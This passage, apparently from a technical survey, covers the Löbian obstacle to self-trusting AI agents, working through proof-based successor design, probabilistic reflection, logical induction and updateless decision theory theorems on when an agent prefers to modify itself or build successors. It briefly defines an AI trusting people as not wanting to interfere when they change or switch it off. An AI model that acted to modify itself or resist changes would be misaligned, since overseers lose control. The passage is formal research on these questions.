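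| Disjunctive trust | A or □A | The first half gives W(A) by capture, and the second because every theorem is assertible |

The box rule also avoids the error caused by deleting every □. To make that error, an agent would have to infer W(A → B) from "if W(A), then W(B)", and axiom 5 gives only the converse.

The box rule makes the agent more dependent on its axioms being true. Let T be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. T is consistent, and an agent using it under the old rule would still correctly calculate that 1 + 1 is not 8. But the false axiom lets T⁺ prove □(0 = 1), and therefore W(0 = 1). Since everything follows from 0 = 1, every sentence is then assertible, and the box rule would let the agent write 1 and 1. Consistency was enough to prevent mistakes about finite calculations under the old rule, but it no longer is, because the agent can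 now act directly on false theorems about what is provable.

### Handing over the action

In the four puzzles, the agent has to accept a particular sentence and then takes the action itself. A parent that lets its successor act has to accept in advance any judgement the successor might make, which Weaver considers much harder. One way to avoid this is to allow the successor only to prove theorems, as with the assistant that never acts.

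Suppose that both agents use T⁺ and the successor acts only on proofs of b → OK. The parent can prove that b → OK will be assertible for whatever b the successor does. By capture, "the successor does b" is assertible too, so the parent concludes

S → W(OK).

This is weaker than W(S → OK), which the box rule would accept, so the rule needs to be broader still. Suppose it also accepts S → W(OK). A successor of the same design will then act on proofs of b → W(OK), so the parent can conclude only S → W(W(OK)), and each further generation adds another W.

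A parent can tolerate this for a limited number of generations. In MIRI's interview, Weaver describes an agent that accepts nine Ws and builds a successor that accepts only eight, and so on until the last agent has to prove the plain goal. Accepting *any* number of Ws would bring back the failure of the any-depth rule. Let Y be "for some k, the goal is assertible k times over". The parent would need to prove W(Y) → Y. Since T⁺ proves □Y → W(Y), the parent would also prove □Y → Y and then, by Löb's theorem, Y for every goal.

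For an endless line, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so forth. Write W(k, G) for G with k Ws in front. The first agent acts only on proofs of b → W(κ₁, G), the second only on proofs of b → W(κ₂, G), and each later agent uses the next constant. Weaver assumes that the successor is sure to act, or that G counts a fruitless search as acceptable. The parent then proves:

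1. S → the successor does some b for which □(b → W(κ₂, G)), by reading its code.
2. S → for that b, W(b → W(κ₂, G)), because every theorem is assertible.
3. S → for that b, W(b), by capture.
4. S → W(W(κ₂, G)), from lines 2 and 3.
5. S → W(κ₁, G), because κ₁ = κ₂ + 1.

Line 5 is what the parent needs to approve its successor. The successor can approve a third agent in the same way, and so on indefinitely. All the agents use the same theory, so premise 2 holds, and only their action rules differ. Weaver argues that these rules are in effect equivalent, even though each later agent's rule looks stricter because it accepts one fewer W. The constants have no definite values, and shifting them by one turns any agent into its predecessor without changing what it can prove.

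### What the constants stand for

The new axioms are consistent with the original theory because a proof can use only finitely many of them. If a proof uses κ₁ to κ₁₀, we can set κ₁₀ = 0, κ₉ = 1, and so on up to κ₁ = 9. But no natural numbers satisfy all the axioms at once, because the constants would have to keep falling by one forever. κ₁ would have to be larger than every natural number, so only structures with infinitely large elements can contain such a sequence. Fallenstein's κ, by contrast, can be any natural number, and its value sets how many steps a safety goal covers.

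Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and calls this "a fairly reasonable intuition for a formal system that is admittedly nonstandard". The intuition fails when the line of agents is endless. If κ₁ were a billion, the line would end after a billion approvals with an agent that had to prove G itself, but with Weaver's constants there is no such agent. The action b in line 1 may be to build another successor, so if G is "someone eventually presses the button", every agent can pass the job on and nobody ever presses it. The second theorem offers little protection, because it covers sentences with any finite number of Ws. Weaver assumes that a version of it holds for the system with constants, but does not prove one.

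Weaver also calls the two endless constructions in the 2013 paper "nonstandard", and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless the problem itself changes. In the interview, Weaver says that a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong makes this idea precise, and relates it to procrastination, since an agent that may build a duplicate of itself has to worry that the duplicate will build another duplicate. Weaver also says that "something essential is missing from our current problem description", and prefers Fallenstein's approach to the other existing ones.

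### A belief held outside the logic

Weaver adds the weaker standard to the agent's theory as a new predicate. In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Morgan Rogers proposes leaving the theory unchanged and basing trust in its proofs on experience. The symbols of a formal language have no meaning until someone connects them to things in the world. Whether a theory's theorems are true depends on this connection, and Rogers argues that the theory alone cannot guarantee it. A chess program whose rules omit castling may reason perfectly from those rules and still draw false conclusions about the game. An agent should therefore test its belief in its own proofs against experience, and revise its logic when the belief fails. Rogers compares this with David Hume's problem of induction, which is that no purely logical argument shows that the future will resemble the past.

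Rogers had thought that adding the belief "T is sound" to T as an axiom would make the theory inconsistent. In the discussion of *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Abram Demski, who later co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, replied that this confuses two beliefs. Adding "T is sound" simply gives a larger theory, and is safe if T is in fact sound, whereas adding "T, together with this very belief, is sound" makes the theory inconsistent.

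Rogers accepted the distinction and proposed that both agents hold the larger theory but act only on proofs in T. Demski saw two ways to read this, neither of which helps. If the parent may act only on proofs in T, it cannot approve the successor, because the approval depends on the soundness of T. If only the successor is restricted to T, which Demski compared to a "frontal lobotomy", it is weaker than its parent.

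Part of the disagreement was about what trust means. Rogers held that a definition under which an agent cannot trust itself must be faulty, and that the obstacle disappears with a better one. For Demski, trusting an agent means being willing to hand critical tasks to it, and the 2013 design fails this test whether or not one calls it a test of trust. Demski later regretted having insisted on a definition that forces the obstacle, and noted that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had only claimed that Löb's theorem *seems* to create one. But Rogers accepted the mathematics of the 2013 paper and did not present a modified agent in the exchange.

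Löb's theorem can still apply when the extra assumption is called a belief. Ahrenbach examines a logic of knowledge and belief by Kraus and Lehmann in which the agent believes that whatever it believes is true. Löb's theorem applies to belief in this logic, as it does in KD45, so the agent believes everything.

In a related debate about implicit commitment, philosophers ask whether someone who accepts a theory is thereby committed to accepting that it is sound. *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach 2026) gives a short proof that a system cannot meet such a commitment by proving its own soundness schema. Of the three derivability conditions, the proof needs only necessitation, as in the Knower paradox. Weakening the other two, as some logics of belief do, therefore does not let a system prove the full schema.

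Rogers is right that people rely on logics whose soundness they cannot prove within those logics. The designers of a proof-based agent do so when they switch it on. The obvious way to make the agent do the same is to add a rule that lets it act on a proof of □OK as well as on a proof of OK. With this rule, the agent can approve a successor that acts only on proofs of OK. But a successor that follows the new rule may act on a proof of □OK, which leaves the agent with □□OK, and the rule does not let it act on that.

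## Probabilities in place of proofs

All the agents discussed so far believe only theorems and act only on proofs, so a parent has to be certain that its successor's actions will be OK. An agent could instead give each sentence a probability and approve a successor that will very probably do well. This changes premise 1, since the agent's beliefs are no longer just theorems, and premise 3, since it can act without a proof.

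### Knowing one's own probabilities approximately

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász looked for a system that assigns probabilities to every sentence of a language, including sentences about those same probabilities. Write P(φ) for the probability that the system really gives to φ, and P⌜φ⌝ for the expression that stands for this number in the system's own language. Yudkowsky's forum post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) states the link between the two, which is called the *reflection principle*. For all numbers a and b:

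if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P⌜φ⌝ < b) = 1.

If the system gives φ a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

Yudkowsky's example shows why the margin matters. Let W be the sentence "you assign this statement a probability less than 30%".

1. Suppose P(W) is below 0.3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P⌜W⌝ < 0.3. That is what W states, so P(W) = 1, which is a contradiction.
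2. Suppose P(W) is above 0.3. The system is then certain that P⌜W⌝ > 0.3, so P(W) = 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. So P(W) is exactly 0.3.

From outside the system, W is false, because P(W) is 0.3, which is not less than 0.3. If the system knew P(W) exactly, it would also conclude that W is false and lower P(W) to 0. Instead, it assigns a 30% chance that P(W) is very slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is very slightly over. It is certain that P(W) is above 0.2999.

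The four authors proved that probabilities of this kind exist for every sentence at once. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, because a language that cannot define its own truth can still describe its own probabilities almost perfectly. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one participant called the loss of exact statements modest, because programmers already avoid testing whether two decimal numbers are exactly equal. A bigger drawback is that the proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that the probabilities exist but not how to compute them.

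### Where Löb's proof stops

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation, also from 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong reworked Löb's proof, replacing "T proves φ" with "φ has a probability of at least 1 − a", for some small number a. Necessitation and distribution still hold, although the uncertainties add up in distribution. For example, if an implication has probability 0.99 and its first half has probability 0.96, its second half has probability at least 0.95. But "provable implies provably provable" fails. A system that gives φ a probability of at least 0.96 cannot always be confident that it does so, only that the probability is at least some slightly lower figure, such as 0.95.

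To see the effect, suppose the system proves "if φ has probability at least 0.9, then φ". Let L be equivalent to "if L has probability at least 0.95, then φ". The system can then prove each of these steps:

1. Suppose L has probability at least 0.96.
2. Then the system is at least 99% sure that L has probability at least 0.95.
3. L states that φ follows from this, so φ has probability at least 0.95, by distribution.
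4. So φ is true, by the supposition about φ.

This proves "if L has probability at least 0.96, then φ". In Löb's original proof, the corresponding line is L, and φ follows from it. Here L is slightly stronger than the statement proved, because it also covers probabilities between 0.95 and 0.96. A smaller margin shrinks this range but cannot eliminate it.

Armstrong also found a counterexample to a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, so no other proof of it can succeed. The system can prove 0 ≠ 1, so it can prove that 0 ≠ 1 has a probability above 0.9. If it can also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that 0 = 1 has a probability below 0.1. It can therefore prove "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the first half is false. If the theorem held, the system would then prove 0 = 1, which it does not.

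This is the instance of the soundness schema that a consistent theory cannot prove about itself. But the system cannot prove "if φ has probability at least 0.9, then φ" for every φ. Let φ be "this sentence has a probability below 0.9". The conditional is then equivalent to φ, so proving it would give φ a probability of 1 and make it false. A parent that reasons with probabilities can therefore at most hope to conclude that its successor's confident beliefs are probably true.

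### Why this does not yet give tiling

Without Löb's theorem, there is no general proof that such an agent must distrust its successor. To show that the agent will approve a successor, somebody has to specify how both choose their actions and then derive the approval. Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong did not do this. Yudkowsky also warns that the obstacle is not resolved until somebody has a computable version of the probabilities and a worked example of an agent that uses them to modify itself.

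Losing Löb's theorem also has a disadvantage. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, a later forum post, notes that some programs use the theorem to cooperate after reading each other's code, and that this method does not carry over directly to probabilities.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described a choice that the reflection principle fails to settle. Let G be "I give this sentence a probability below 10%", so that P(G) = 0.1. Action A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B always pays $5. With a 10% chance of G, A is worth $9, so the agent should choose A. But the agent's probabilities can satisfy the reflection principle even if it is certain that it will choose B and considers G more than 50% likely given that it chooses A. If it evaluates each action using probabilities conditional on that action, it values A at less than $5 and chooses B, as it expected. Another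 participant explained that the principle need not hold conditional on an action that the agent is sure it won't take. An agent that compares possible successors has to consider many such actions.

The system is also limited in what it can believe about itself. The principle describes the system from outside, but a parent that wants to rely on a similar successor would like to believe that the principle holds. The forum post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that the system must give probability zero to both its own coherence (that its probabilities obey the usual laws) and a version of the principle in its own language holding together. The post came out of work that aimed to strengthen the system by repeatedly conditioning on its own reflection principle, which requires the principle to start with positive probability.

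### Almost certain that someone will press the button

In the technical report "Procrastination in probabilistic logic", Fallenstein found that agents using the new system can also fall into a form of the procrastination paradox, in which every agent leaves a task to its successor.

In a simple example of this, the agents are numbered in a line, and each one presses the button only if it assigns a probability below 0.99 to some later agent pressing it. Let Bₙ be the statement "agent n or some later agent presses the button". There are two cases for each n.

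- If P(Bₙ₊₁) is below 0.99, the system is certain that it is, by the reflection principle. It is then certain that agent n will press, so P(Bₙ) = 1.
- If P(Bₙ₊₁) is at least 0.99, then so is P(Bₙ), because Bₙ follows from Bₙ₊₁.

Either way, P(Bₙ) is at least 0.99 for every n, so every agent leaves the button to the others and nobody presses it.

If the probability is above 0.99 throughout, the system is almost sure that some agent will press, but also certain of each particular agent that it will not. The laws of probability that the system obeys cover only finite combinations of sentences, so they do not rule this out. Herreshoff's first theory had a similar flaw, since it proved every instance of a general statement but refuted the statement.

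*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* notes that the reflective oracles that lead to the same paradox came out of this probabilistic logic. Fallenstein suggested restricting agents to continuous utility functions, for which events far enough in the future make almost no difference. Like the discounted rewards that stop a proof-based agent from waiting, this restriction has the drawback of ruling out some goals. Someone who wants a civilization to last forever may not agree that some finite lifetime would be almost as good.

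### A good bet from someone who knows the coin

Probabilities also create a difficulty that proofs do not. Suppose an agent can either take a sure $25 as its fallback or accept a bet on a fair coin that pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails. The bet is worth $30 on average, so a checker that compares expected values will let the agent accept it.

Now suppose the suggester has already seen the coin and proposes the bet only on tails. The agent then gets $10 on tails and its fallback of $25 on heads, or $17.50 on average. Every proposal passes the checker's test, but the agent does worse than if it had never bet.

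A proof cannot mislead an agent in this way. If T is sound and proves that an action leads to OK, then the action does lead to OK, whatever the suggester knows and why ever it proposed the action. An expected value is right only relative to certain information, and a proposal to bet can be new information. The checker could account for this by calculating the bet's value given that the suggester proposes it, which is $10. But it would then need to understand how the suggester chooses its proposals, a requirement the 2013 design avoided.

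The missing information can be mathematical. Suppose the payoff depends on whether a distant digit of π is even, and the successor has calculated the digit but the parent has not. The parent may reasonably assign a probability of 1/2 to the digit being even. A parent that builds a cleverer successor will often lack mathematical information that its successor has.

### A market in mathematical sentences

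Such cases require a theory of how probabilities should change as an agent thinks for longer. Ordinary probability theory does not provide one, because it gives every logical consequence of the axioms a probability of 1 from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a theory based on a market. Each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. Meanwhile, a slow program lists the theorems of a theory such as Peano arithmetic.

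Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader is a strategy that a program can generate in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader *exploits* the prices if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits its prices.

This one condition makes the prices follow mathematical patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems whose proofs are very long. If their prices stayed low, a trader could profit by buying a share in each one and waiting for the proof. The prices must therefore approach $1, even if each proof appears only much later. For digits of π that nobody can predict efficiently, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents.

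These prices are computable, unlike the 2013 probabilities. On day n, the algorithm combines the traders' strategies into one and searches for prices at which the combined strategy can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the sentences turn out. Such prices exist because the amount traders buy must vary continuously with price, without sudden jumps. For a sentence like "the price of this sentence is below 30 cents today", the price therefore approaches 30 cents, much like P(W) in the earlier system.

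A logical inductor also handles consistency more reasonably than a proof-based agent. For any search length that a program can specify, an inductor over Peano arithmetic learns to assign high probability to the search finding no contradiction. Con(T) can be neither proved nor disproved in the theory, and the inductor's probability for it approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1, so the inductor never becomes certain either way.

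### Trusting a later self

An agent that trusts its future reasoning should not expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction, and logical inductors satisfy this condition in the long run. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain why the condition is not enough for trust. Suppose a reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.5 and expects its later self to learn whether φ is true, but then to believe φ only if it is false. Its expected future probability is still 0.5, so it meets the condition even though it does not trust its future beliefs.

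The self-trust property is stronger. Roughly, it states that

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

For example, a logical inductor may currently assign φ a low probability. But it will still assign φ a probability of at least about 95% conditional on its later self assigning φ more than 95%.

Taken literally, the formula is false. Let φ be "my later self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the present self should give it a probability of 0 in that case. The theorem avoids this by blurring the condition. Let w be a weight that is 0 when the later probability is at most p, rises steadily to 1 as that probability goes from p to p + δ, and stays at 1 above that. Let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and let E be the expected value today. The theorem is then

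E(1(φ) × w) ≳ p × E(w),

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as the days go by. The present self sees its later belief only approximately, and this is enough to stop it from outguessing the later self on paradoxical sentences.

In the register puzzle, the parent could be a logical inductor today and the successor the same inductor after another year of calculation. Let φ be "the plan that the successor will favour leads to OK". The parent does not need to know what this plan is. Suppose the successor does nothing when its confidence in φ is 95% or less, and becomes steadily more likely to act as its confidence rises from 95% to 96%. The parent can then expect at least about 95% of the successor's actions to turn out OK. This is a probabilistic version of line 2 of the original derivation. Both agents use the same theory, and the property holds for an endless series of later versions.

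A related theorem helps with the coin. When a continuous rule picks out cases based on the later self's beliefs, the present self expects the bet in those cases to be worth what its later self will think it is worth. So the parent should let the successor value the bet using everything it has learned by then, rather than approve the bet in advance at $30. On tails, the successor will turn it down. The theorem doesn't cover a suggester that knows something the successor's own probabilities do not reflect.

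### From self-trust to a design that tiles

The guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor would still meet the definition if all its probabilities were set to 0 on the 23rd day. A parent deciding on day 23 whether to build a successor therefore gets no assurance from the theorem. The known bounds on how quickly the probabilities improve are poor, and there is no obvious way to focus the algorithm on the question that matters for the decision.

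The property also concerns the later beliefs of the same reasoning process. If the parent wants to replace that process with a better one, it needs a separate reason to trust the replacement. Even a successor that acts only with 95% confidence takes a risk each time it acts, and these risks add up, which Yudkowsky wanted proofs to prevent.

A logical inductor also doesn't choose actions. To compare two successors, an agent has to ask what would happen if it built each of them, even though its program may already determine which one it will build. In 1993, a mathematician could have said sensibly what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Now that the theorem has been proved, assuming it is false implies every statement, including 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that a logical inductor answers such questions reasonably, and they list the problem as open.

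Martín Soto and Demski tried to fill this gap in 2023 by combining logical induction with updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have committed to before learning anything. Demski and colleagues report that the resulting version was "not a very good one" and did not lead to a tiling theorem. They had to add further conditions on the probabilities even to define it.

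One difficulty is that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so commitments based on them are close to arbitrary. Ideally, the agent would act as if it had taken its later calculations into account whenever this was to its advantage, but it is not yet clear how to achieve this. Another difficulty is that the agent has to weigh all the states of belief it might later reach, but on any given day it assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities is far longer than any of them. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modification, Bayesian logical induction, which extends the probabilities to these long sentences so that each day's change counts as learning from an observation.

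In 2025 Demski and colleagues conjectured that two more conditions would make a tiling result possible. The first is that expected values add up properly even in very long sentences. The second is that an agent that believes a general statement believes its long instances to the same degree. They expect the result to be more realistic than their existing theorems for agents that maximize expected utility, "if still woefully unrealistic".

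## Expected-utility maximizers that do not want to modify themselves

A logical inductor can trust its later beliefs, at least in the long run, but it does not choose actions. Demski and colleagues start with agents that take whichever action has the highest expected utility, so the agents need no proof before they act (premise 3) and do not settle for an outcome that is merely good enough (premise 5). Their beliefs are probabilities, which also loosens premise 1. Premise 6, that an agent should not have to work out in advance what its later self will do, should still hold.

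Trust is also defined differently here than in the 2013 construction, where the parent had to show that building its successor leads to an acceptable result. Here, one agent trusts another if it can modify the other and does not prefer to. The two can be the same agent at different times. Trust is always relative to a list of possible modifications, and a design tiles if its earlier versions trust its later ones.

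This is a weaker demand in that a parent can trust a successor it expects to lose $1,000, as long as no modification on the list would do better. But the definition also covers relations that the 2013 paper left out. People trust an AI system in this sense if they have no reason to wish that it decided differently, and an AI system trusts people if it does not want to interfere when they change it or switch it off.

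### Acting as one would have committed to act

An agent that maximizes expected utility may still want to rewrite itself. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. Before the toss, the agent can foresee this and would want to turn itself into an agent that pays, so its design does not tile.

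Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this incentive. The agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, and it calculates with its *prior*, the probabilities it started with. It therefore pays the $10.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. Suppose the coin has an unknown bias, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over what the agent would have done after other practice tosses, the agent should pay no matter what it saw, even if nearly every toss was heads. Updateless agents therefore depend heavily on having a sensible prior.

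There are two versions of the theory. Both use the idea of a policy, which assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. (Memories count as part of the observation.) With u for utility and E for the expected value under the prior, the rules are:

- *UDT 1.0*: after observing o, do the action a with the highest E(u, given that I do a after observing o).
- *UDT 1.1*: follow the policy π with the highest E(u, given that I follow π).

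Dai moved from UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1 in 2010 because an agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. Green both times earns $10, red both times earns $5, and one of each earns nothing. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and picks green twice. UDT 1.0 considers one press at a time. If it is 90% sure that it presses red in the other round, red is worth 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 and green only 0.1 × $10 = $1, so it presses red. It makes this mistake whenever it assigns a probability above two thirds to pressing red in the other round.

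### One big choice, or many that already agree

Demski and colleagues compare modifying with not modifying by pairing each self-modifying action with an ordinary one that looks the same from outside. For example, they pair a robot resoldering its own circuits with the robot pretending to solder. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behaviour without modifying anything.

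The theorems also assume that the world is fair. *Policy Fairness* states that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. In a fair world, an agent may lose utility for walking east, since it can walk another way, but not for running a program written in C++ instead of Python. Without some assumption of this kind, no design could tile, because agents could lose utility for not modifying themselves.

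Theorem 1 follows almost immediately. Any policy that involves self-modification has an effective policy that behaves the same way, so by Policy Fairness the two are worth the same. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

But no agent in this theorem has to trust another, because UDT 1.1 settles every action in one calculation and later only looks up the answer or repeats the calculation. The calculation is also far too large to carry out. For the successor with 20 yes-or-no sensors and two possible actions for each pattern of readings, UDT 1.1 must compare 2 to the power 1,048,576 policies.

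UDT 1.0 makes each decision only when it arises, so it is a better test of premise 6. Theorem 2 shows that it does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action, given Policy Fairness and a further assumption called *Policy Coordination*. Under Policy Coordination, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action in that policy must look at least as good as the action the agent takes. The button problem violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but each green press looks worse to an agent that expects to press red.

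For the proof, suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is just as good as its actual one. By Policy Coordination, pretending to make the modification must then look at least as good as making it, which contradicts the strict preference.

The agent's decision rule has little to do with why it trusts itself. Demski and colleagues criticize their own theorem because the agent's self-trust comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

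### Theorem 3, step by step

The third theorem tries to derive the agent's trust from what it knows about its decision rule. It has five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modifying action changes what the agent does after exactly one other observation, and the action it forces there is not another self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: modifying is worth the same as pretending to modify, given that the agent will take the forced action anyway.
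- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: if the agent knows only that its later action will be the one that belongs to the best pair of actions, it expects at least as much utility as from the best pair it could name. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option at which a quantity is highest.)
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
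- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, without necessarily knowing which action the rule will pick.

Let m be a self-modifying action that the agent could take after observing o. Let m̂ be the pretended version of m, and let b be the action that m would force after another observation, o′. Write V(a) for the expected utility given that the agent does a after o, and V(a, c) for the expected utility given that it also does c after o′. Below, a ranges over actions that do not modify the agent.

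1. V(m) = V(m̂, b), by Fine-Grained Fairness. Limited Self-Modification ensures that b is the only thing m changes.
2. V(m̂, b) ≤ the highest V(a, b), because m̂ is one of the possible values of a.
3. This is ≤ the highest V(a, c) over all pairs, because b is one of the possible values of c.
4. This is ≤ the highest V(a, "the later action that belongs to the best pair"), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
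5. This equals the highest V(a, "the later action that looks best on its own"), by Action Coordination.
6. This equals the highest V(a), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent already knows that it will do what looks best, so the extra condition tells it nothing.

So V(m) is no higher than the value of the best ordinary action, and the agent has no reason to prefer m.

Up to line 3, the later action is a particular one that the agent could name, but from line 4 on, the agent has only a description of it. This is why Demski and colleagues count the result as Vingean, meaning that it respects premise 6. The step plays the same role as line 2 of the 2013 derivation, which took the parent from "the successor has proved that b is OK" to "b is OK". Löb's theorem does not block the new step, but the paper has to assume that the step holds.

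Action Coordination excludes the agent that expects to press red. If that agent could press green now and lock in green for the second round, it would be sure of $10 instead of $4.50, so it would want to modify itself. An earlier version of the proof, in the paper's appendix, makes the stronger assumption that learning what the agent does after one observation never changes which action is best after another. The button problem always violates this, because the best button is whichever one the agent presses in the other round. Action Coordination can hold there if the agent thinks it is likely enough to press green.

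### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

An agent can fail to trust itself even when it expects its later self to press the right button. Suppose it has not calculated which button its rule will pick in the second round, and gives green a 90% chance and red 10%. Pressing green now and leaving the second round to its later self is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9, while pressing green now and locking in green for the second round is worth $10. The agent therefore strictly prefers to modify itself, although its later self would have pressed green anyway.

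Four of the assumptions can hold here, but Faith in Joint Argmax fails. The agent values the best pair it can name at $10, but it values "whatever belongs to the best pair" at only $9 because it is unsure what that is. To satisfy the assumption, the agent must either be sure what that is or overestimate the value of its later choice.

Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The later self also uses the same prior as the earlier one. It has finished a calculation that the earlier self has not, but the model does not allow for a successor that reasons better than its predecessor.

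Yudkowsky looked for a tiling result for such agents in a 2014 report for MIRI. He considered agents that maximize expected utility and replace themselves at each of a series of stages, and tried to find when one would choose a successor of the same kind. The candidate condition he analyzed ran into the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated.

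For example, suppose a successor can take a sure $10 or one of a hundred gambles. Each gamble is worth $8, but the successor's estimates are off by up to $5 either way. The highest estimate will probably be close to $13, so the successor takes that gamble and gets $8 on average. A parent that knows how unreliable the estimates are would rather build a successor that subtracts a few dollars from each of them. This problem does not arise if the estimates already allow for error. Faith in Joint Argmax excludes the problem by assumption, since it requires that the agent never expect less from the chosen option than from the best one it can name.

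Demski and colleagues concede another weakness. The assumptions place one expected value inside another, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The system that Christiano and others designed in 2013 allows this approximately, but it is not computationally feasible.

The limit on self-modification matters even more for the original question, because building a successor replaces the agent's choice after every later observation, while Theorem 3 covers a change to the choice after only one. For the agent with 20 sensors, that one observation is one sensor pattern out of more than a million. The theorem also doesn't cover modifications that depend on the current policy or that might fail. Demski and colleagues expect to be able to relax the limit considerably, but not to remove it for agents that learn. No agent will ever have seen all the consequences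 of a modification that changes infinitely many later choices.

### Disruption and learning

The theorems apply the same standard to self-modification as to other actions, as premise 7 requires, but they still need a list of which actions are self-modifying. Attaching a second processor would be as hard to classify here as it was under the split action rule. Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the list and assumes that the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. According to Demski (2025), the idea grew out of Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that separate instances of an updateless agent could communicate, and the first proof sketch was wrong. In the *understanding trust project update* from January 2026, Demski calls the finished paper an incremental improvement.

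A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, deals with the agent's doubts about its own choice. It has no named author or date, so its results are best treated as proposals until someone verifies the proofs. The first step is easy to check, though. If Faith in Joint Argmax falls short by some amount ε, the shortfall stays the same through the rest of the chain, and the agent expects self-modification to be better by at most ε. In the button example, ε is the $1 difference between $9 and $10.

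In the manuscript's next setting, the agent faces the same decision repeatedly and learns what each pair of actions is worth. Under the manuscript's conditions, the average shortfall per round approaches zero. Mistakes can still continue forever if they become rare enough. For example, an agent that misjudged its later self by $1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would meet this standard. As with logical inductors, there is no guarantee for a single decision, such as a parent's one-time choice of whether to build a successor.

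Learning alone does not ensure that the agent chooses the best combination of actions. In one of the manuscript's examples, a first action A is better than B whatever the agent does later. If the later action is good, A is worth 0.9 and B 0.8, and if it is bad, A is worth 0.2 and B 0.1. But if the later action is bad whenever the agent chooses A and good whenever it chooses B, then A is worth 0.2 and B 0.8. UDT 1.0 therefore picks B and misses the best pair, which is A followed by the good action.

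The manuscript's first remedy is to assume that the agent's choice after one observation carries no information about its choice after another. The second is to have the agent try every pair of actions infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of rounds. The agent can test a modification by pretending to make it and then taking the action it would have forced, which limits the danger. This second remedy requires that payoffs stay the same on average and that the agent have endless rounds in which to experiment. Under both remedies, each modification can still change only one choice.

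### A parent that prefers a selfish successor

Fine-Grained Fairness, seemingly the most harmless of the five assumptions, can fail even when nothing in the world rewards or punishes an agent for how it thinks. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes a single-round game in which Alice and Bob each send an agent to play for them. Each agent can pay $1 to give the other side $10, and neither side can observe or predict the other. Alice and Bob can each send either a program that never pays or an updateless agent. If both send updateless agents, the two agents will almost certainly make the same choice, because they reason alike.

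Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to send either kind. She thinks her decision about which agent to send is no evidence about Bob's decision, or about what any updateless agent will do. An updateless agent would pay, since its choice is evidence about its counterpart's. It would earn Alice −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4 on average. The program that never pays saves the $1 and still collects $10 if Bob has sent an updateless agent, so it earns $5 on average, and Alice sends it.

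Alice follows evidential decision theory (EDT), so she chooses the action that would be the best news given everything she has learned. Because she has not observed anything yet, she would make the same choice under UDT 1.0. An updateless parent would therefore also prefer a successor that is not updateless.

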